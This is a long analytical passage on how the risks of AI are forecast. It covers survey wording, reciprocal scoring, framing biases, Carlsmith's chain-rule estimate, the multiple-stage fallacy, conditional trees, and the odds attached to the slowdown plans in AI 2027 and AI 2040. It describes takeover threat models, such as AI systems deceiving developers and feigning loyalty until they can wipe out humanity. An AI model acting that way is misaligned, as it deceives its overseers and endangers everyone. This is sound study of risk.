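In titotal's example, the respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance (p), and the panel has 57 members. She expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 to choose it otherwise. Her expected number of votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21, which is 37 percent of the panel. Asking about the most common choice can also produce a figure different from p. If she thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of recognising rapid progress and a 20 percent chance of seeing it where there is none, she should give "rapid" a 36 percent chance of winning the vote.

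Calculating a respondent's probability of rapid progress from the share she predicted is harder because the survey did not ask for a and b. If she predicted a 23 percent share and assumed that a was 80 percent and b was 10 percent, her probability was about 19 percent. If she assumed 60 percent for a and 5 percent for b, it was about 33 percent. The share and the probability are sure to match only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

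Even then, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, so the result will be close to 0 or 100 percent. If the penalty is the distance between prediction and result, a person who gives an eruption a 51 percent chance should answer 100 percent. LEAP uses the squared distance, so the best answer is the average of the possible results weighted by their probability, about 51 percent. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during the survey. The question was three and a half pages long and mostly described the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said that he had misread it.

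The Institute asked about the panel because it wants to learn which groups forecast well, and it cannot score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" if people still disagree in 2030. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his peers' verdict is more useful than asking for his own, and the Institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal accepted the case for questions that can be scored but doubted that a single question can separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If Bob predicts 50 percent, he may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it, or he may think that panellists will choose at random.

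Karger also said that the dispute did not much affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal agreed that the other findings stood. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction matters for estimating overall risk, because multiplying LEAP's 10 percent risk of catastrophe under rapid progress by 23 percent would treat a share of votes as a probability.

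titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then adding a question about the panel that the Institute could score. Some of the Institute's other surveys have asked for real probabilities of a panel's verdict. In spring 2026 it asked LEAP members how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80 percent.

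Karger and colleagues began surveying economists in October 2025, before the criticism. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. But they also showed respondents LEAP's preliminary averages, including 22.3 percent for "rapid", which could have moved their answers closer to the earlier panel's. Karger and colleagues then report the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, which is a milder form of the same slip.

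Wording does not explain every difference between surveys. When LEAP members answered a shortened version of the economists' survey in February 2026, the median expert gave the rapid scenario 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the original sample. Karger and colleagues suggest that the mix of experts and the timing may explain the gap.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

LEAP can hold a vote in 2030 to judge what happened, but some questions can't be judged later, either because nobody would survive to do so or because they concern a policy that governments never adopted. Ezra Karger and three co-authors proposed a method for such questions in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), and the Institute used it in its 2022 tournament.

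The organisers divide skilled forecasters into groups that do not communicate, and reward each forecaster for coming close to another group's median answer. If a forecaster believes that the other group's members are careful and have much the same evidence as she does, her best guess at their median is the answer she would reach by thinking hard about the question herself. The other forecasters have the same incentive, so everyone has a reason to look for the truth.

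Karger and his co-authors first tested this method on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters rewarded for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded under an ordinary proper scoring rule. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under different policies. Nobody could check most of those estimates, because the country could follow only one set of policies. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from questions that could have been scored the ordinary way.

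Scoring forecasters against another group's median cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supports a 20 percent chance of an agreed slowdown, but every forecaster assumes that great powers never give up a useful technology and says 5 percent. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, they all receive a penalty of zero. A dissenter who says 20 percent receives a penalty of (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, even though her forecast matches the evidence. She would score better by reporting 5 percent, even if she is sure that the others are mistaken.

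When Bouchard criticised LEAP's scenario question, one of the report's authors cited reciprocal scoring as a precedent. The comparison is partly fair, since both methods rely on the judgement of a crowd. But reciprocal scoring compares forecasts that people make at the same time with the same information, while LEAP's panel will vote after five more years of evidence, and a shared mistake about AI progress may be obvious by 2030.

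### Detail, unpacking and the list of options

Seemingly minor changes in wording can have large effects. Bouchard notes that in the survey of AI authors, the median date by which machines would do all human work was 69 years later when the question referred to "occupations" instead of "tasks". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, which earlier analyses had reported separately. Psychologists have studied three effects that are especially relevant to scenarios.

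The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

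Forecasters can rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, even though the two together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension. Similarly, "a serious AI accident in 2029 leads Washington and Beijing to agree to a slowdown" may seem more likely than "Washington and Beijing agree to a slowdown", even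 though the shorter description covers every route to an agreement.

Unpacking, or naming the parts of a category, tends to raise its total. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked students about the causes of death in the United States. On average they gave natural causes a 58 percent chance of accounting for a randomly chosen death. When the question named heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. Tversky and Koehler explain this by assuming that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

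P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A consists of A₁ and A₂, the support for A is no greater than the combined support for its parts, s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. For example, if the support is 1 for "agreement" and 9 for "no agreement", the judged probability of an agreement is 10 percent. If listing ways the talks could fail raises the support for "no agreement" to 14, that probability falls to 1/15, or about 7 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the two governments. Listing ways the talks could succeed would raise the probability instead.

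An "anything else" option does not fully make up for answers missing from a list. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Among those who saw a version without several of the main branches, that share should have risen to about 47 percent to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14 percent. A forecaster who reads a list of AI policies that omits any form of agreement may similarly give too little probability to "other".

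The number of options listed also affects the answer, which is known as partition dependence. People who are unsure tend to start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and the median answer was about 30 percent. Others gave the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, and their median was about 15 percent, close to one in seven.

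Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people are less inclined to spread probability equally across the listed options when they know more about a subject, though even specialists in decision analysis showed this tendency. Little is known about the prospects of a US–China agreement to restrain AI, so forecasters' answers may depend heavily on which options the question lists. Consistency checks usually cannot catch this. Karger and colleagues checked that each respondent's scenario probabilities summed to one, but answers that lean towards equal shares also pass that test.

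A simple model shows how much this could affect the odds of an agreed slowdown. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is 8 percent, and that her answer is three parts belief to one part equal shares. These weights are invented, and real people will differ. If the survey offers only "agreed slowdown" and "no agreed slowdown", an equal share is 50 percent and she answers

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 50 = 18.5 percent.

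Now suppose it offers six options: an agreed slowdown, a unilateral American slowdown, a unilateral Chinese one, a race, a race in which the rivals sabotage each other, and anything else. An equal share is now 16.7 percent, and she answers

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16.7 = 10.2 percent.

| Options in the question | Equal share for an agreement | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or no agreement | 50% | 18.5% |
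| Six options, one of them an agreement | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Six options, three of them kinds of agreement | 50% in total | 18.5% in total |

The last row shows that a long list of options does not always lower the figure. If the survey splits agreements into a cap on computing power, a complete halt and a joint research project, and leaves only three options for everything else, her total for agreements returns to 18.5 percent. In *AI 2040*, two of the five policies open to the president involve a deal with China, so splitting the probability equally would give a deal 40 percent. Published odds for an agreement are far below that, which suggests that the forecasters hold a definite view. But her answer can move between 10 and 18.5 percent without any change in her beliefs, and that gap is more than half the width of the 5 to 20 percent range given for *AI 2040*'s plan.

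A survey can reduce the problem by giving randomly chosen groups different lists and comparing the results. Bouchard similarly points out about LEAP that researchers can't tell how much a question's wording affected the answers if they ask only one version of it.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

People's estimates of very small probabilities depend on the format in which they answer. Bouchard reports that in the Institute's experiment with college graduates, those who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median estimate of 5 percent. The group that saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" had a median estimate of 1 in 15 million.

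The notation may not explain all of this, because the "1 in X" group had also seen the examples, and reading the odds of a lightning strike may have led them to think in millions. The percentage format has its own bias, because people tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is already 1 in 100. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067.

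Scoring rules give people little reason to estimate very small probabilities carefully. If someone believes an event has a 0.01 percent chance but exaggerates it a hundredfold and reports 1 percent, her expected Brier penalty rises by only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001.

One of LEAP's authors replied to Bouchard that this was a problem of measuring low probabilities, different from question phrasing in general. The author said the Institute was testing framing within LEAP and would publish more about the tests later. The format is a much greater threat to estimates of extinction than to the odds of an agreed slowdown, which are 5 to 20 percent, or 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. Most people can handle odds of that size in either form. The format could still distort the slowdown figure if a survey divided agreements into many narrow types and respondents gave each one at least 1 percent.

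### What a slowdown question has to specify

A forecaster can't give a slowdown a meaningful probability without knowing what would count as one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote an unusually concrete definition for its own AI scenarios. Under its methodology, a "multilateral AI safety agreement" exists if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, establish a binding framework. The framework must restrict the development of AI models above a certain threshold of computing power, risk or capability, either everywhere or outside designated international companies. The Centre considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it, so its definition didn't need the additional detail that a forecast would require.

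The question has to name the parties, because a deal between two governments is easier to reach than one between 20. A forecaster who is pessimistic about the Centre's agreement may be more hopeful about a bilateral one. The question also has to specify the restricted activity. A ban on training models above a fixed amount of computing power would be far more demanding than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, yet newspapers might describe either as an agreement to restrain AI.

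Verification is missing from the Centre's definition. Two governments could sign a binding text that gives neither any means of discovering whether the other complies, and a forecaster might reasonably think this several times as likely as a deal with inspections. A deadline is needed too, since an agreement has more chances to appear by 2040 than by 2030. So is a minimum duration, or a pact that collapses after a month will count as a success. A question that covers all five points might read:

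> Will an agreement between the US and Chinese governments enter into force by 31 December 2030 that bans both countries from training AI models above a stated amount of computing power, lets inspectors check compliance, and remains in force for at least twelve months?

The organisers would still have to set the amount of computing power, specify what access inspectors need, and name someone to settle doubtful cases. A panel could settle them, provided the survey asks for the probability that most panel members will answer yes.

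Each added condition makes an event less probable, but a more detailed description can make it seem more plausible, which leads to the conjunction fallacy. One way to catch this error is to ask forecasters about a series of increasingly specific events: any agreement on AI between the two governments, one that limits training, one that also provides for inspections, and one that also lasts a year. If a forecaster's probabilities rise at any step, they are inconsistent. The answers would also show whether two forecasters who say 5 and 20 percent disagree about what the governments will do or have different agreements in mind.

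## Breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying

Forecasters can also calculate the probability of an outcome by splitting it into the steps that would lead to it, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. Several published estimates of the risk from AI use this method. Critics object that someone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look improbable, including events that later happen.

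### The chain rule

Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Adding another event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

The last factor is the probability of C given that A and B have both happened. A forecaster who instead uses the overall probability of C ignores what she would have learned from A and B happening.

Suppose a new AI model has a 50 percent chance of having a hidden flaw. A flawed model fails any given safety test 90 percent of the time, and a sound one fails 10 percent of the time. Before any testing, the chance of failing each test is 50 percent, and multiplying three of these gives a 12.5 percent chance of three failures. But one failure makes a flaw more likely, which raises the chance of failing the next test to 82 percent, and a second failure raises it to 89 percent. The correct chance of three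 failures is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high. When an early step makes a later one less likely, multiplying the original probabilities gives an answer that is too high.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be, so it need not kill everyone. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

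Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans succeed. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

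| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
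| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first figure from his own forecast of AI progress. His main doubt about the second was that collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them being an APS system. He found the third hard to judge. Developers select AI systems by their behaviour and don't directly control the systems' goals. But testing should expose many problems, and a system that successfully pretends to be safe is a rather specific possibility.

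For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to give some warning, and developers to have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he expected less responsible developers to take the risk and put pressure on the others, and he was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. His risk estimate therefore already assumes low odds of cooperation, and anyone who thinks an agreed slowdown is likely has reason to lower the probability of this premise. The fifth figure reflects the large gap between $1 trillion in damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) and the loss of human control everywhere.

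Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the result. When he entered pessimistic and optimistic values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity.

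In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small increases compound when six probabilities are multiplied, so raising the first five to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent would be enough to double the product.

### What other people gave the same premises

Carlsmith also stated his argument as three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy invited, gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 percent in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, for a product of 77 percent. Most of the remaining 23 percent came from the possibility that there was more time than he expected.

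Other invited reviewers used the six-premise version. One arrived at 3.5 percent and another at 30 percent. A third gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1 percent and premise 5 a probability of 0.5 percent, which brought his product down to 0.00002 percent. One or two very small factors make the whole product very small, whatever the other factors are.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The median estimates were 80, 90 and 58 percent for premises 1 to 3, and 25, 5 and 40 percent for premises 4 to 6.

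The superforecasters' medians imply a 42 percent chance that the first three premises are all true, twice the 21 percent implied by Carlsmith's figures. But if those premises are true, the superforecasters' medians imply only a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with his 25 percent. They differ most on premise 5, whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

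Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2 percent, but their median probability for all six premises together was 1 percent. A gap like this can appear even when every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. The fivefold gap therefore doesn't prove that splitting a question lowers the answer. Suppose three people judge two steps. The first gives them 10 and 10 percent, the second 10 and 90 percent, and the third 90 and 10 percent. Their products are 1, 9 and 9 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median for each step is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent.

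A better test compares each person's product with the same person's direct guess. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their two figures differed. In separate questions, they gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4 percent risk, more than twice their answer for the six premises, but the separate questions cover 130 more years and don't restrict how the catastrophe happens.

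Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little because the superforecasters' written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, their record on long-range questions was less proven, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. He also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on premise 6, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics. But that premise doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since replacing their 40 percent with his 95 percent would raise the product of their estimates to only 0.5 percent.

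### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought his 77 percent was probably too low, partly because he had reached it by multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had earlier named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best an even chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

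Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory doesn't show that the 2 percent estimate was wrong. The 25 percent is more revealing, because a candidate who survives four difficult stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, and his chances at the remaining stages should rise. The comparison with the markets is somewhat unfair to Silver, though, because traders had also seen seven months of other news.

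Yudkowsky blames the fallacy on several habits, and Jeff Kaufman quotes and responds to his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). People multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones, or they know to use conditional ones but can't imagine how much a series of surprises would change their minds. In the safety-test example, a forecaster who raises her second and third estimates only halfway towards the correct values gets 23 percent instead of 36.5 percent.

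People also forget that an outcome may have other causes. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of reaching the outcome by one route, so the total probability is at least that high. Carlsmith accepts this and describes his figure as a lower bound.

Finally, people avoid probabilities close to 100 percent because such numbers sound overconfident. If each of ten steps really has a 95 percent chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 60 percent. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85 percent gets about 20 percent. Anyone who wants a low number can get one by listing more steps, and readers may mistake the longer list for thoroughness.

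A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to agree on whether someone has committed the fallacy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and estimated a 2.6 percent risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control from misaligned AI. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape:

| Way of escaping, if the earlier ones fail | Probability |
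|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The risk is the chance that all five fail, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8. The blogger knew about the fallacy and said he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying this doesn't guarantee that the blogger had done it. He particularly objected to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty at every stage. By the fifth stage, a forecaster is supposed to be imagining a specific world in which training, alignment research and near misses have all failed to help.

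Harms also named routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human influence. The blogger had separately given misuse 8 percent, about three times his 2.6 percent for misalignment. Quoting the 2.6 percent as the total risk from AI would omit most of the danger he saw.

The near-miss stage depends on the kind of cooperation that other forecasters consider unlikely. In a paraphrase the blogger accepted, Harms describes it as catching dangerous AI systems, shutting them down and banning them worldwide until researchers solve alignment. The blogger's 60 percent is far above the 5 to 20 percent that *AI 2040* gives its own plan, although his estimate is for a world where AI has already done something frightening. If he used 10 percent instead of 60, his total risk would rise from 2.6 to 5.8 percent.

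### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's estimates an egregious example of the fallacy. The estimate concerned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Kaufman replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones. For instance, he gave little weight to the possibility that simulating his brain would cost too much, because computers would probably be very cheap by the time anyone could do it. He could think of no other route to revival with a significant chance of working, and he had no motive to add needless obstacles because he had wanted cryonics to work.

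He conceded that it is very hard to imagine a series of events as vividly as if they had happened. His first version also had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone came to a 75 percent chance of failure, a mistake he later corrected.

Kaufman thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much trouble a project will be. He adds that businesses routinely multiply steps to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that this works much better than a single guess. But businesses can measure what happens at each step, while nobody has data on how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to human disempowerment, so their success with this method is weak support for Carlsmith's use of it.

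In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends splitting a scenario into steps because leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. Someone who says "5 percent" without listing any steps has still made assumptions about timing, incentives and alignment, and may not have noticed them. Direct guesses are also prone to the conjunction fallacy. He meant his three-premise version as a check on the six-premise one, but he admits the check was weak because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

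Splitting a question can also push the answer up. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out, the opposite error arises when someone lists many alternative ways for an event to happen. If there are n independent routes, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten routes to disaster with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance of disaster overall. If the true figure for each route is 1 percent, the overall chance is only about 10 percent, but few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one. Harms gives an example that exaggerates the danger in this way. Someone who says that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given survival so far, implies a 63 percent chance of disaster over the century, but may have no opinion about a particular year such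 as 2093.

Yudkowsky recommends not using staged estimates at all. His criticisms are a good reason to distrust a low product, especially one from a long list of steps with no allowance for other routes. But a direct guess can also hide assumptions and miss routes, and it gives critics less to examine. If Carlsmith and the superforecasters had published only their totals of 5 percent and 1 percent, readers wouldn't have learned that the superforecasters, despite their lower total, were more worried about alignment being difficult. A forecaster can also make both estimates and look for the cause if they disagree.

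### Conditional trees

Breaking a scenario into events can also show what would change a forecaster's mind, even if nobody multiplies the probabilities together. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the 2022 tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors.

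Interviewees then named an event that they thought was at least 10 percent likely and that would considerably change their estimate, usually one that could happen by 2030. They gave a new probability of extinction assuming the event happened, then moved on to further events, typically by 2050 and 2070, that would signal still more danger. The result is a tree in which each event has a "yes" and a "no" branch, and each path ends with a different risk of extinction.

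Most of these ideas were too vague to resolve, so the researchers rewrote them as 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers, and judgements from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a smaller set. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in that set. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered three or six questions. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 17 percent and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent.

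McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer to a question should change a forecaster's belief on average. Let U be extinction and c the event in the question. The forecaster's current belief is P(U), and it will move to P(U|c) if the event happens and to P(U|not c) if it doesn't. The measure weights the size of each move by its probability:

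VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The researchers report a question's value as the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove. A question scores 0% if its answer is certain in advance or would not change the forecast, and 100% if its answer would settle whether extinction will happen.

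A rare event can be worth watching for if it would raise someone's estimate of the risk enough. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent. He gave one event only a 0.5 percent chance but said it would raise his estimate to 10 percent. The formula scores the question about that event at 0.0020 out of a maximum of 0.0079, or 25 percent. If another person with the same starting estimate thought an event was 40 percent likely and would double her estimate, the question would score only about 4 percent.

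These are the average scores for some of the questions:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
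| By 2070, investment in AI is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about concrete harm, and the experts from questions about whether alignment was working. The exact ranking of the questions is unreliable. The superforecaster with the 25 percent score raised his group's average for the question about people losing access to money and voting from about 0.5 percent to 3.6 percent. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group.

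To build a full tree, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the most informative questions. Seven responded. Their average estimate of extinction risk had by then risen to 0.94 percent because two of them had raised theirs. On the most alarming path, where all four events happen, the average would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10 percent, which is still lower than the experts' existing estimate.

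McCaslin and colleagues also compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

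The comparison somewhat favors the interviews. Most of the 13 questions had already scored well in a preliminary round, and the same eight superforecasters judged both rounds. The sites' questions were included because many people had answered them, and popular questions are often interesting in themselves rather than as signs of something else. All the scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

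Two low-scoring questions concern a race and a slowdown. The first was whether, by 2030, either the United States and China would both be spending heavily on AI, with little research collaboration and similar economic strength, or private investment would be very high with no dominant company. It removed only 0.3 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction and 0.4 percent of the experts'. The second, a question from the forecasting sites about restrictions on computing power, removed 0.13 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the experts didn't answer it. These scores could mean that the respondents expected governments' choices to make little difference to the risk, although a "yes" to the race question could also reflect competition between companies rather than between governments.

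## Published odds of an agreed slowdown

Some of the most detailed published odds of an agreed slowdown are in *AI 2040*, which recommends one. Five of its six authors gave probabilities for the plan they propose and for the main alternatives. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had only two endings and gave no probability for either.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a single story until late 2027, when it splits into two endings. By then AI systems do most of the research at the leading American company, and its staff find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it. The AI systems pretend to be loyal until people have given them so much power that they no longer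 need to, then wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee narrowly votes to stop, brings in outside researchers and builds safer systems.

The second ending is a unilateral slowdown. The United States and China reach an agreement in it, but only after the American company has built superintelligence, so the agreement doesn't delay it. The race ending also has a treaty, but the two countries' AI systems arrange it at humanity's expense, and it isn't an agreed slowdown either.

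The authors wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and found it harder to write because they had to steer a bad situation towards a good result. Kokotajlo's statement to Lawfare that *AI 2027* was a best guess at every step therefore fits the race ending better. Even the slowdown ending is fairly grim, because it leaves a small group in charge of the world's most powerful AI. The AI Futures Project now summarises *AI 2027* as a prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

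The slowdown ending also needs a lot of luck. The staff have to notice the deception in time, the vote has to go the right way, and the researchers have to make their systems safe within months. *AI 2040* is critical of this course. According to Hamamoto, it directs readers to the slowdown ending as an example of a company using part of its lead to work on safety, an approach it calls "better than Plan D [the race], but still a bad plan". It predicts that the safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ridicules the idea that anyone could solve alignment in three months. He puts the chance of an AI takeover on this course at 70 percent, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20. How much luck the ending needs therefore depends on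 how hard alignment is, which the co-authors dispute.

### The branches of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* has more branches, and its authors gave them odds. The definitions and figures are in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement by co-author Eli Lifland, which Hamamoto summarises. The last column shows Lifland's median estimates of how long AI would take to go from automating programmers' work to being capable of taking over from humans, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029.

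| Plan | What happens | Time to takeover-capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | An international deal slows AI development, lets countries check compliance and makes AI research public | About 6 years |
| B, sabotage | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks alone |
| C+, domestic regulation | American rules slow development by at least two months, without sabotage | About 1.5 years |
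| C, spending the lead | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without domestic regulation | About 1.1 years |
| D, race | Developers go at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety | About 1 year |
| S, shutdown | Governments halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No estimate |

Plans A and S are agreed slowdowns. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China declare their large holdings of AI chips in the first year, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. By the end of that year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Other countries join, and research then restarts in public. In Plan S, China accepts an American proposal for a worldwide moratorium. People can keep using existing AI models, but governments ban research into better algorithms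 and monitor most of the chips. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but recommend Plan A because they expect a moratorium to collapse within about a decade.

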